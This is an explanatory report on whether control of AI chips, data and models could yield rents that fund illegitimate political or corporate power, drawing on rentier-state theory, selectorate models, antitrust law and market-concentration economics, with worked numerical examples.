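# AI Compute and Data Monopolies as a Means of Financing Illegitimate Power

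## What it means to pay for power with a controlled resource

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems depend on compute (the capacity of specialised chips to train and run them) and on data (the text, images and records they learn from). A few companies make the chips, and a few own most of the data centres that house them. Some writers worry that whoever controls these inputs could use the income from them to take or keep power that nobody granted. They draw on an older argument about oil states, whose rulers can pay soldiers and supporters out of export revenue instead of taxes.

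The argument describes a loop in which control of a resource yields rent, and the holder spends the rent on protecting that control. Rent here is income above what it takes to keep the resource in production. The holder may spend it on supporters, armed force, influence over officials or keeping rivals out. The loop can break at any step. A competitor may undercut the price, a government may tax the income away, paid supporters may defect, and many owners spend the money on something else.

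The political scientist Stephen Van Evera called a resource that feeds such a loop "cumulative", meaning that it "helps its possessor to protect or acquire other resources". Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, object that almost everything fits this definition, because owners can exchange most valuable things for others. The loop is therefore a truism unless the spending produces entrenchment, in which the holder uses a position of power to make that position harder to remove.

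A holder can also gain power directly by refusing to supply the resource. Before the Second World War the United States provided about 80% of Japan's oil, and Ding and Dafoe describe the effect of the 1941 American embargo on Japan's forces as devastating. The United States gave up sales to exercise this leverage rather than buying it with rent from the oil. Withholding works only while the target lacks a substitute. In the First World War Britain cut Germany off from Chile, which produced almost 80% of the world's nitrates, an ingredient of explosives. Germany held out partly because its chemists had learned to make synthetic nitrogen.

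An oil embargo soon hurts industrial countries because they burn too much oil to stockpile it easily. Chips keep working for years after delivery, so refusing to sell more of them slows the buyer's growth. But a company that rents out chips over the internet can stop a customer's work the same day.

### Rent, market power and monopoly

If an oil well costs $20 a barrel to run, including the return its investors need to keep their money in it, and oil sells for $80 a barrel, the owner earns a rent of $60 on every barrel. In general, rent is (p − c) × q, where p is the price, c is the full cost per unit, and q is the number of units sold. If anyone could drill an equally good well, newcomers would do so until the price fell towards $20 and the rent vanished. Rent lasts only where something keeps newcomers out, such as geology for oil or a long head start in manufacturing for chips.

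High profit is weaker evidence of rent than it looks. Suppose five companies each spend $1 billion developing a chip, and only one of the chips sells. If the winner takes in $5 billion above its production costs, it earns five times what it spent on development, but the five companies together only break even.

Market power is a firm's ability to hold prices or terms above the competitive level. A monopoly, strictly speaking, is a single seller. The Congressional Research Service's *The Distinction Between Monopoly and Monopolization in Antitrust Law* uses the word more loosely to mean effective control of a market by one entity or a group, without implying wrongdoing. People who speak of compute and data "monopolies" nearly always use the word in this looser sense.

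American courts apply a stricter test for monopoly power, which they define as "the power to control prices or exclude competition". *Competition And Monopoly*, a U.S. Department of Justice report, collects the rulings. The department withdrew the report in 2009, but that did not affect the rulings. In the case against the aluminium producer Alcoa, Judge Hand considered a market share of 90% enough, doubted that 60 or 64% would be, and ruled out 33%. Courts also look for barriers to entry, since a large share gives a firm little power if rivals can quickly expand.

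Whether a company counts as a monopoly depends largely on how a court defines its market. Du Pont once made over 70% of the cellophane produced in the United States, but the Supreme Court defined the market as all flexible packaging, of which cellophane made up less than 20%. Critics replied that customers had begun to consider other wrappings because du Pont had already raised its price as far as it could. The same dispute arises over whether Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, dominates a separate market for those chips or has a share of a much wider market for computing hardware.

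### When power is illegitimate

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* follows the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as the ability to get the outcomes one wants, even when others resist. Power is illegitimate when its holder gained or kept it outside accepted rules, or when the people subject to it cannot hold its holder accountable.

Lawful wealth does not meet that description. A company that grows rich by selling better chips has broken no rule, and American law allows even a monopolist to charge monopoly prices. In a 2004 ruling quoted in *Single-Firm Conduct*, the Supreme Court called this "an important element of the free-market system", because the prospect of such profits encourages innovation. A firm breaks the law when it wins or protects its position through anticompetitive conduct.

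Power seized or kept against the rules is just as easy to classify. Examples include a ruler who pays soldiers to void an election and a firm that bribes a regulator. *The Morality of Monopolization Law* describes a less conspicuous case, a 2005 decision against the leading manufacturer of artificial teeth, which had kept rival manufacturers out by tying distributors to exclusive contracts. This is a small example of the loop, because the company used its market position to preserve that position.

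The hard case is lawful influence that escapes accountability. Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, publishes a "constitution" that describes how the model should behave. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, complains in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* that the document promises good intentions but gives users no way to object if those intentions fail. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, warns against mistaking transparency for institutional legitimacy. But as *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* notes, the constitution also tells Claude to refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even when the request comes from Anthropic. This instruction constrains Anthropic if Claude obeys it, though the company wrote it and can presumably rewrite it.

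People disagree about such cases because they disagree about what accountability requires. On one view, the formal routes are enough. Customers can leave, legislatures can pass laws and courts are open, so if nobody acts, the public has acquiesced to the influence. On this view, a stricter standard would also condemn newspapers, trade unions and universities, which voters don't elect either. On the opposing view, accountability depends on whether anyone could use those routes in practice. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the institute Forethought, argues in an interview presented by Zershaaneh Qureshi that checks and balances evolved to work at human speed and may not carry over to vast AI workforces. She thinks extreme concentration of power could happen without a coup.

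Part of this dispute is about facts. A company is more accountable to customers who could switch within a month than to customers who have no other supplier, so whether its influence is accountable depends partly on its market power. The rest of the dispute is about how much unelected influence a society should accept, which market-share figures can't settle.

### From lithography machine to AI model

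Producing an AI system starts with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The most advanced chips rely on extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that use it. Those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). ASML sells them to chip manufacturers such as TSMC, in Taiwan. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that TSMC makes about 90% of leading-edge logic chips, based on figures from about 2025.

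A processor also needs fast memory beside it, or it sits idle waiting for data. Cutting-edge AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory in the same package, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are its main producers. Nvidia designs its chips and pays TSMC to make them, and IAPS estimates Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 80 to 95%. TSMC also makes the AI chips that Google designs, so a customer who leaves Nvidia for Google still depends on TSMC. Economists call a stage like this, with so few suppliers that one of them can cut off others, a chokepoint.

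Finished chips go into data centres, often tens of thousands at a time. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, of the kind Amazon announced in 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Newer sites are far larger. An owner with all the chips it wants may still have to wait for permits and a power supply.

Most AI developers do not own such sites. They rent chips from cloud services, mainly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud outside China. They use the chips to train a model, processing a huge body of data, some from the internet and some labelled or graded by paid workers, and adjusting the model's weights, the numbers inside it, until its outputs improve. Answering each user request also takes chips, and many developers charge by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word.

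Money moves back up the same supply chain, from user to developer to cloud service to chip designer to factory. Companies at any stage can collect rent if their buyers have no alternative. A powerful supplier can also take much of the profit that a company further down the chain would otherwise have kept, so controlling the final product does not guarantee large profits.

### What makes a resource controllable

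A controllable resource is something valuable that its holder can count, keep others from using, and sell or withhold. Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute controllable. They were explaining why governments could regulate AI through its hardware, but an owner needs much the same properties to charge for a resource or deny others access to it.

Few companies supply compute. It is detectable because large clusters fill industrial buildings and draw conspicuous amounts of electricity, although satellite images don't show what the chips are computing. It is excludable because whoever possesses a chip can disconnect it, and capacity that one customer is using is unavailable to others. It is also quantifiable, since anyone with access can count the chips and multiply by their rated speed.

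Sastry and colleagues rated compute, data, talent and trained models on this scale. The oil column below is this report's addition and uses the same scale.

| Property | Oil | Compute | Data | Skilled staff | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | High | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | High | Medium | Low | Low |
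| Supplied by few | Medium | High | Low | Medium | High |

Oil rates only medium for concentration because, as IAPS points out, the production of cutting-edge chips is even more concentrated. Data is easy to copy, though an owner can keep it private. Skilled people can resign, and an employer cannot measure talent the way it counts processors. Few organisations can produce the best model weights, but a thief can copy them, and a developer that has published its weights cannot take them back.

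Being easy to detect is also a disadvantage for the holder, because a tax office or regulator can find the same data centre that the owner can fence and guard.

Compute's high marks are not permanent either. Sastry and colleagues observe that better algorithms reduce the number of computations needed for a given level of performance each year, while the number needed for the most capable models rises. IAPS emphasizes the second trend, because developers use each saving to train something larger. Both trends can hold at once. A company that sells last year's capability will see its price fall, while one that controls access to the frontier can keep charging rent, provided that more compute keeps producing better models.

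### Why governments want such resources

Ding and Dafoe try to identify which valuable goods deserve a government's attention. They score an asset by multiplying its importance, the degree to which private firms or military services neglect its wider effects, and the degree to which those effects favour one nation over its rivals. Because the factors are multiplied, an asset that scores zero on any of them does not qualify. Machine guns are essential to infantry, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so they need no special strategy.

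Ding and Dafoe give three reasons why the wider effects are neglected. The cumulative logic applies where early entrants gain advantages that keep later ones out, as with aircraft engines, and the firms that overcome the barrier earn rents. The infrastructure logic covers technologies such as railways, which raise productivity across an economy in ways their builders cannot charge for. The dependency logic covers goods such as wartime nitrates, which have few suppliers and few substitutes, and where each importer ignores the risk that a cut-off poses to the whole country. Oil and chips fit all three. Whoever controls such a resource can therefore seek power both by spending the rents it earns and by withholding the resource from those who depend on it. For AI as a whole, however, Ding and Dafoe consider the infrastructure logic the most important, and that logic is about spreading a technology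 widely, which conflicts with hoarding it.

IAPS goes further and likens compute to oil, calling it scarce, controllable, concentrated, and useful to both economies and armies. It cites a report that OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. John Villasenor, writing for the Brookings Institution, argued that American limits on chip sales had pushed Chinese companies to use computing power more efficiently, and that China would end up with both efficient methods and its own advanced chips. IAPS replies that if scarcity were an advantage, countries would put tariffs on imported AI chips and companies would sell theirs off, but they do the reverse. This shows that buyers want compute, but not that a buyer who is refused will stay dependent, and Sastry and colleagues expect denial to strengthen the incentive to build a separate supply chain.

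The two routes to power also conflict, because a supplier that cuts off a customer for political ends loses that customer's payments and gives its competitors a reason to expand. American firms held around half of the world market for chip-making equipment when Ding and Dafoe wrote, which gave Washington a means of restricting China's access. But equipment makers depend on worldwide sales, and vendors in Europe and Japan could take the orders that American firms had to decline.

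## The view that AI income frees rulers from the people they govern

In the older argument about oil states, a government that depends on taxes needs its people to work, declare their incomes and pay, which lets them ask for something in return. A government that sells oil abroad needs much less from its people. Some writers on AI expect many more governments to be in that position once machines generate the income people now earn as wages.

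### Rentier states

The economist Hossein Mahdavy applied the term "rentier state" to oil exporters such as Iran in 1970. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, built on Mahdavy's definition and listed four features of such a state: rent dominates the economy, the rent comes largely from abroad, few people help produce it, and the government receives most of it. In the Arab oil states of the time, oil supplied more than 90% of government revenue but employed no more than 2 or 3% of the workforce.

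Beblawi considered it crucial that the rent come from abroad. A landlord who lives on rent from local farmers depends on their harvests, so a country with many landlords still needs productive workers. An oil exporter can manage without them because foreign customers pay. By this test, a country whose AI companies sell mostly to firms at home is not a rentier state, however large the rents. The analogy with oil holds there only if the firms buying AI no longer need many workers either.

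A rentier state collects little from its people and hands out a great deal. Giacomo Luciani, who edited a book on the subject with Beblawi, called such states allocative, as opposed to productive states, which rely on taxing their own economies. In the early 1950s Kuwait's ruler, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim, bought land from prominent families at prices that bore little relation to the market, to give them a stake in the new state. Most citizens who wanted a government job could get one. Beblawi argued that people who paid almost no tax demanded far less say in politics, and he noted that democracy began partly in disputes over taxation.

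### Whom a ruler has to pay

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, use a formal model to work out how much a ruler must give away and to whom, which Beblawi did not do. In the model, leaders care above all about staying in office. Each leader depends on a winning coalition, the people whose support the leader cannot do without. Its members come from the selectorate, everyone with a real say in choosing the leader. A directly elected president needs the support of about half the voters, while the head of a military government may need only a small group of officers.

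The leader can reward supporters with private goods, such as cash and contracts, which go only to the coalition. Public goods, such as roads and courts, benefit everyone. Spending cannot exceed revenue:

R + N × t × f(g) ≥ p × g + W × z

On the left, R is income that arrives whether or not citizens work, such as oil rent or foreign aid. Each of the N taxpayers produces f(g), which rises with the amount of public goods g, and the government taxes this output at the rate t. On the right, p is the price of public goods, W is the number of people in the coalition, and z is what each member receives in private goods. The leader keeps any revenue left after this spending.

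A leader who needs few supporters (a small W) can buy their support cheaply with private rewards, while one who needs millions does better to spend on public goods such as roads. Members of a small coalition also settle for less, because they have more to lose by changing sides. A rival can offer them a fortune but may replace them after taking office. If a leader needs 1,000 supporters from a selectorate of a million, a defector has only a one in a thousand chance of a lasting place in the next coalition.

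Some public goods, such as a free press and freedom of assembly, make people more productive but also help a leader's opponents organise. A leader who fears a revolt can either provide more public goods, so that people have less to complain about, or restrict the ones that help opponents organise. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith explain in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance* that restriction damages the economy, so a leader who relies on taxes loses revenue, while one with plenty of rent is hardly affected.

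The 2008 paper illustrates the choice with invented numbers. The public is too disorganised to revolt when the coalition has fewer than 39 members, and too content to revolt when it has more than 662. Between those sizes, the leader cuts public goods if the coalition has fewer than 494 members and expands them if it has more. In the simulations, rent typically raises this threshold, so more leaders choose to cut public goods.

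In this model, rent gives the leader a stronger reason to shrink the coalition, since there is more to keep, but does not shrink it by itself. Supporters normally resist a purge because each of them might be its victim, so a leader has to act suddenly. Six days after becoming president of Iraq in 1979, Saddam Hussein read out the names of 68 supposed plotters at a party meeting while armed guards removed them, and those who remained cheered. Rent also gives ordinary citizens more reason to overthrow a ruler with a small coalition, because they receive little of the money and would receive much more under a democracy. Such a ruler has more to fear, so the model predicts restrictions on the press and assembly.

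### The intelligence curse

In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI capable of most human work would put governments and companies in the position of the rulers of oil states. They imagine an AI system in 2030 that does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, a saving of at least 80%. A company that buys it can stop hiring junior staff without dismissing anyone. Better systems then replace more senior employees, and companies that hold out lose business to those that don't. Drago and Laine accept that regulation, unions and inertia could slow this down.

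Money would then buy results more reliably. Investors today struggle to find, judge and recruit talented people, but anyone with enough chips could run another copy of a first-rate AI researcher. People who own capital would need fewer employees, and people who live by their work would lose both their wages and their main way of pressing demands.

Drago and Laine think powerful organisations look after people because people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power. They expect a government to stop spending on schools and support for the unemployed once its money comes from AI, because it will no longer recover what it spends. A government that taxed its AI companies heavily to support everyone else might fall behind rivals that let their companies reinvest. Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger than the resource curse, the tendency of resource income to harm a country's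 government or economy. Oil still takes some people to extract, and it runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries.

They think incentives win in the long run, though they do not claim that incentives determine every outcome. One of their examples is the change from bronze to iron. Bronze was so scarce that it could equip only a small warrior elite, so power was concentrated. Iron armed whole armies, and economic inequality fell. The example shows that technology can change who matters to a ruler, though it concerns weapons rather than taxes.

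Drago and Laine also say that states came to treat people better because moral ideas changed and there was wealth to act on them. AI would add to that wealth. A government with no financial reason to help its people could still do so more cheaply than ever, so even a little goodwill or electoral pressure might lead it to help them a great deal. Their best-case scenario is a richer, more unequal Norway in which everyone lives well and almost nobody can change their position.

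### Does schooling still pay?

Suppose the citizens of an invented country earn 100 billion a year and the government takes 20% of it in tax. Schooling would cost the government 2 billion and raise citizens' earnings by 15%, or 15 billion. Tax revenue would rise by 3 billion, so the government would gain 1 billion. Now suppose that AI takes over most work and citizens' earnings fall to 20 billion. The same schooling would add only 0.6 billion in tax revenue, so the government would lose 1.4 billion on it. The government would still collect 20 billion in total if the owners of the AI systems earned the other 80 billion and paid the same 20%.

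Oil has a different effect. If the original country gained 20 billion in oil income, its revenue would double, but schooling would still cost 2 billion and bring in 3 billion. A ruler who cared only about money would therefore build the schools. Rent alone does not remove the incentive to invest in people, but replacing their labour does. Drago and Laine conflate the two when they write that better schools earn oil states no extra money, which is true only where the state does not tax its people.

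Many oil states hardly tax their people. Suppose the ruler uses the oil money to cut the tax rate to 5%, and so avoids having to bargain with taxpayers. Schooling then brings in 0.75 billion in tax, which is less than it costs, although people are as productive as before.

| Invented country (billions) | Citizens' earnings | Tax rate | Oil or AI revenue | Extra tax from schooling | Gain after cost of 2 |
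|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rent | 100 | 20% | 0 | 3 | +1 |
| Oil, same taxes | 100 | 20% | 20 | 3 | +1 |
| Oil, taxes cut | 100 | 5% | 20 | 0.75 | −1.25 |
| AI does most work | 20 | 20% | 16 | 0.6 | −1.4 |

Schooling pays for itself when the extra tax it brings in, which is the tax rate times the percentage rise in earnings times the earnings themselves, exceeds its cost. At a 20% tax rate, this schooling breaks even when citizens earn about 67 billion, so losing a third of their earnings would make it unprofitable. Other investments would stay profitable after a larger fall. If teaching children to read cost 1 billion and brought in 10 billion, it would still bring in 2 billion after earnings fell by 80%. A government following these incentives would cut university places long before primary schools.

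Drago and Laine propose watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They write that the curse is taking hold when rich countries' accounts start to resemble those of these three states.

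The share of a government's revenue that comes from rent is a poor test of whether its people are still worth investing in. The hypothetical oil state that keeps taxing its people gets half its revenue from rent but still profits from schooling. Norway and the Congo have similar shares and very different governments. The share does measure how much of its revenue a government could still count on if its people stopped cooperating. A better test of the incentive to invest in people would be how much extra tax the government collects when a worker gains a skill.

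### How the money changes politics

Rent affects rulers mainly through politics, by letting them avoid negotiating over taxes and by funding patronage and police. Suppose that closing newspapers and banning public meetings lowers citizens' earnings by 10%. A ruler who taxes earnings of 100 billion at 20% loses 2 billion in revenue, with or without oil, but a ruler with another 20 billion from oil can use it to cover the loss. If AI has already reduced citizens' earnings to 20 billion, the same crackdown costs only 0.4 billion. Replacing labour with AI therefore makes repression cheaper for the ruler, who can also tax AI to pay for it.

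*AI Behavioral Science* (2025) describes a model with similar implications by the economist Daron Acemoglu and co-authors. The government in it can redistribute income, regulate automation or repress its people. Automation and repression are complements in the model, so more of one makes the other more attractive.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that all this could happen without any ruler planning it. In its account, governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, willing soldiers and cooperative taxpayers. It cites South Korea and Taiwan, whose authoritarian governments had to invest in education and which became democracies about two generations later. If AI systems come to produce much of a country's output, they will also produce much of its tax revenue. The government then has less reason to develop its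 people's abilities and loses less by taking away their civil liberties.

Kulveit and colleagues describe taxation as one of the major drivers of democracy, so losing taxation would weaken the pressure on governments but not remove it. A government that stops funding schools breaks no rule. Its power becomes illegitimate when it uses AI revenue to escape the control of voters and courts, which having that revenue does not force it to do.

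Redistribution may not solve the problem. *Position* (2026) proposes taxing AI use by the token and urges governments to pass the tax before they lose the incentive to help their citizens. The paper exaggerates the oil analogy when it claims that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Beblawi found public services in the Arab oil states usually adequate and sometimes excellent. An objection that Kulveit and colleagues raise against redistribution in general also applies to the proposal. When a government taxes AI and pays the proceeds to its citizens, they rely for their living on a government that no longer depends on them. A fund that paid citizens directly and that ministers could not raid would help for as long as the law protecting it held.

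### What would have to be true

The argument assumes that AI replaces most human labour. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) classes people who doubt this as optimists, but reports that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, both expect demand for human labour to disappear. Both men sell AI, so they have an interest in making large claims about it. Replacement also depends on firms choosing to adopt AI. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) models the gap between what AGI (artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI that can do most jobs) can do and what firms use it for. Profitability and the difficulty of reorganising limit adoption, and replacement stays partial if new kinds of work appear quickly enough. In the invented country, schooling would remain profitable as long as new jobs kept earnings above 67 billion.

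A few owners would also have to control the AI or the compute it runs on, because competition would otherwise pass the rent on to customers. Critics point out that chips, unlike oil fields, are manufactured goods that others can learn to make. Ownership matters even where AI does replace labour. If citizens owned the systems that had taken their jobs, educating them would bring in little revenue, but the government would still have to raise its revenue from them. Drago and Laine's remedies aim for this kind of ownership by giving ordinary people AI that they control.

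AI income can free rulers from the people they govern only if it reaches those rulers through taxes, state ownership or fees. A government whose companies buy AI services from abroad might lose wage tax revenue without replacing it. It would have less reason to pay for schools, but it would be short of money and still depend on its people.

Finally, the view holds only if no strong institution stands in the way. *Natural Resources and Institutional Development* calls institutions restrictive when they let a broad coalition of citizens check the ruler. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, leaders with large coalitions spend much of their rent on public goods, because nothing else would keep so many supporters. *How to Count AIs* (2026) similarly argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The example of pensioners is encouraging, because most of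 them have stopped working, yet they vote and rich democracies spend heavily on them. But it is not decisive, because working people pay for those pensions and expect to draw them one day, and every democracy so far has needed the work of most of its citizens.

### When a company collects the rent

Oil revenue in the states Beblawi described went directly to governments, whereas AI revenue goes to companies first. Beblawi thought that if a few private owners held the rent, either they would seize political power or the political elite would take the rent from them without major disruption.

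A company needs its employees, its customers and the permission of the state, but it has no population to educate. Drago and Laine point out that technology companies offer skilled staff high salaries, free meals and laundry service because those people could work elsewhere. Staff who are hard to replace can also influence management by objecting to its decisions and threatening to resign. A company that could run on AI labour would have no reason to offer these benefits and much less reason to listen to their objections. Its customers could still leave if they had another supplier.

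The state remains the larger obstacle, because it can tax, regulate or break up the company. Drago and Laine expect AI developers to collect rent from almost every business that uses AI in place of workers, and to gain economic power that only states have had before. If the AI owners' 80 billion in the invented country escaped tax, the government would be left with 4 billion from its citizens. A company that offered the government 5 billion a year in return for favourable laws would then provide more revenue than the whole population.

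The company would then gain power because the government was poor and dependent, whereas oil income makes a ruler independent. A desperate government might equally seize the company's data centres. Its threat to do so would be credible if the data centres were on its territory, but much less credible if the company could serve the country from abroad.

### Selling to people without wages

One objection is that AI companies need customers too. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and most households can spend only because someone in them works. If wages collapse, the companies that were supposed to profit from replacing workers will see their sales collapse too.

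However, needing customers does not give any one company a reason to pay them. If a company gave a household $100 and the household spent it all on the company's products, the company would get its own money back but would have to supply the goods. Each company would prefer that the others give customers money to spend. A government could make them all contribute, and companies that sell to ordinary households might welcome this, but the solution again depends on the government.

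Drago and Laine answer that the buyers need not be ordinary people. Wealthy owners and governments have their own projects to spend on, such as colonising Mars or securing their own position, and companies can sell each other land, energy, chips and robots. In such an economy, café chains would fail while landlords and energy companies prospered. Nothing in economics rules this out, since a product's buyer can be an army or another company.

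The answer is easier still for a single country that exports AI, because foreign customers can pay for it, as they do for oil. But the world as a whole has no foreign customers, so as long as AI companies earn most of their money from businesses that ultimately sell to households, a worldwide collapse in wages would also cut the AI income that rulers were supposed to live on. To avoid this, owners and governments would have to replace most household spending with their own, a far larger change than any oil state has needed.

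## The view that market power buys political power

Some economists and critics of monopoly expect AI companies to become too powerful even if AI never replaces most workers. A company that dominates an important market has profits to spend on politics and a strong reason to spend them. Railways, oil companies and banks have all spent money this way, and the argument applies to AI as long as it is another profitable market with few sellers.

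### The Medici vicious circle

In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, Zingales (2017) describes a loop in which money brings political power, which is then used to make more money. He names it after the Medici, the family that dominated Florence. In many Italian cities of the late Middle Ages, rich families took over self-governing communes and ran them for the benefit of their businesses.

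Suppose a new law would raise an industry's profits by $100 million, and lobbying for it would cost $5 million. A company with 1% of the market would gain $1 million, so it would not pay for the campaign, but a company with half the market would gain $50 million. As ProMarket, a blog that Zingales helps to edit, points out, companies in competitive markets also have little profit to spare for lobbying. A dominant company has more money and more to lose, because politicians may want to tax or break up whatever makes it so profitable.

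The English East India Company received a 15-year trading monopoly in 1600. When Parliament chartered a competitor, the company's shareholders bought enough of the competitor's shares to force a merger. The company then lent the Treasury £3.2 million in return for a renewed monopoly. Through further lobbying and bribes, it kept most of its trade until 1813 and the tea trade until 1833.

Modern companies can offer officials future jobs instead of bribes. Zingales argues that such an offer is more credible from a company that is sure to survive. In 1998 the bank Citicorp merged with the insurer Travelers to form Citigroup, although American law prohibited the combination. Robert Rubin, then Treasury secretary, worked to persuade fellow Democrats to change the law. He left office in July 1999, the day after the House of Representatives passed its version of the bill, and in October he joined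 Citigroup in a role that paid $15 million a year and carried no operating responsibilities. The timing does not prove that the job was a reward, and the bill had wide support in both parties.

Companies spend very little on lobbying compared with what they earn. Google spent $16 million on it in 2014, about 0.02% of its revenue. Zingales suggests that small sums are enough because the public is poorly organised, and because officials know what a future employer would like without being told. He therefore judges corporate power by the political outcomes companies get. A 2015 paper by Thomas Lambert, which Zingales cites, found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to act against banks that lobbied, though those banks may have differed from the others in other ways. Zingales also notes that Congress lengthened copyright whenever Disney's rights to Mickey Mouse were about to expire. But Congress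 did not extend it again before the earliest Mickey Mouse films lost protection in 2024.

Governments have broken the circle before. American railway and oil magnates of the late nineteenth century corrupted politicians on a large scale, yet Congress banned corporate donations to federal candidates in 1907 and strengthened antitrust law in 1914. In January 2013, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American antitrust agency, dropped a case against Google although its staff had concluded that Google was unlawfully maintaining a monopoly in search. Zingales wonders whether 427 White House visits by employees of Google and associated entities played a part, but his count runs to October 2015, nearly three years after the decision. The Justice Department later proved in court that Google had an illegal monopoly.

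AIER, an American free-market institute, objects that Zingales overlooks how governments could take control of companies. But he does discuss regimes such as Suharto's Indonesia, where the ruler handed out monopolies, and he thinks a business sector too weak to resist the state is also dangerous. AI profits could therefore help entrench either a company's owners or a ruler who controls the company.

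### Power through dependence

The economist Albert Hirschman described how a country can gain power through trade, without bribes or campaign donations. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, summarises Hirschman's 1945 book on trade and national power as arguing that a large country draws smaller ones into trading with it and then exploits their dependence. Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe.

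Suppose a small country sells half of its exports to a large neighbour, and these goods make up 1% of the neighbour's imports. If the trade stopped, the small country would be in crisis while its neighbour looked for other suppliers. The neighbour may never need to threaten to stop the trade, because the small country's ministers can foresee the consequences themselves.

A public agency that runs its records and AI tools on one company's cloud service depends on that company. If moving to another supplier would cost $50 million, the agency saves money by accepting any worse terms that cost it less than that. A government that depends on the company may also hesitate to investigate it, which would protect the company's profits without any spending on lobbying. But dependence can be mutual, as when a large AI developer buys so much computing from one cloud company that the cloud company also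 depends on the developer.

### Why a few companies may sell the best models

Customers become dependent when they have few alternatives. Korinek and Vipra (2024) explain in *Concentrating Intelligence* why the market for large AI models could end up with few sellers. A developer pays for training once, however many people use the model. The compute for training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost an estimated $130 million. Adapting a trained model to a particular use costs far less, as does answering each request.

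The average cost per user is F/n + v, where F is the cost of training, n is the number of users and v is the cost of serving each one. Suppose training costs $1 billion a year and serving a user costs $20 a year.

| Users | Training cost per user | Cost of serving a user | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $100 | $20 | $120 |
| 100 million | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| 500 million | $2 | $20 | $22 |

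A company with 100 million users could charge $40 and make a profit of $1 billion. At that price, a newcomer with 10 million users would lose $800 million. Further growth helps less, since going from 100 million to 500 million users saves only another $8 per user. Size also matters less when people use AI heavily. If serving a user cost $200 a year, the average cost per user would be $300 for the smaller company and $210 for the larger one.

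There are also economies of scope, because one model can serve many industries. If training a model from scratch cost $1 billion and adapting it to legal work cost $50 million, the owner of an existing model could enter the legal market for a twentieth of a newcomer's training cost. A newcomer could avoid most of this disadvantage by starting from an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

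The number of developers that can survive depends on the cost of training and the size of the market. If 200 million people each pay $40 and half of that revenue goes to serving them, the remaining $4 billion can support four developers that each spend $1 billion on training. If training rises to $3 billion, only one can cover its costs unless the market grows. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier systems has roughly tripled each year. They consider it unclear whether costs or expected revenue will grow faster.

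A model's popularity can bring its developer further advantages. Users' conversations provide some training data, though Korinek and Vipra do not think they are the main source of improvement. Many users also stay with a product out of habit. The developer with the best model can use it to speed up work on the next one, and could pull steadily ahead unless progress becomes harder too quickly. But a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else signs up, so AI models lack the network effect that helped concentrate earlier internet markets such as social networking, where people join because others have.

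The market had not tipped towards one company when Korinek and Vipra wrote. Their first draft, in September 2023, said OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of its competitors, but by November 2024, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4. They caution that early internet platforms also competed at a loss for years before a few survivors began earning monopoly profits.

### Extending control along the supply chain

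A company that dominates one stage of AI production can use its position to gain control of another, for example through exclusive supply deals. Microsoft invested close to $14 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft, which was also developing competing models, could use this leverage to strangle OpenAI. Microsoft did not do this, and the exclusivity ended in 2025.

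Another method is bundling. *Artificial Power*, a 2025 report by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, objects to cloud companies adding AI features to software their customers already use and raising the price. Google did this with its Workspace office software. A company selling a competing assistant then has to persuade those customers to pay for a second product.

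Cloud companies and chip makers also invest in their customers. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff reported that the developers had agreed to spend much of the money invested in them on their investors' cloud services. They worried that such deals could limit other developers' access to computing and make it harder to change suppliers, but did not conclude that the deals were illegal.

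Suppose a cloud company invests $1 billion in a developer, which spends $800 million of it on the cloud company's services. If those services cost $400 million to provide, the cloud company has paid a net $600 million for a stake that would cost an outside investor $1 billion. It gets this discount only if the capacity would otherwise have been idle. When chips are scarce, it could have sold the same services to another customer for $800 million, so the stake costs it the full $1 billion. Such deals can also make demand look stronger than it is, because the cloud company's sales include money it supplied. If the developer fails, the cloud company loses a customer as well as its investment.

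Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, Mistral and other developers that rely on its chips. These customers can make demands too, as when OpenAI insisted in October 2024 that its investors, including Nvidia, not invest in competing developers.

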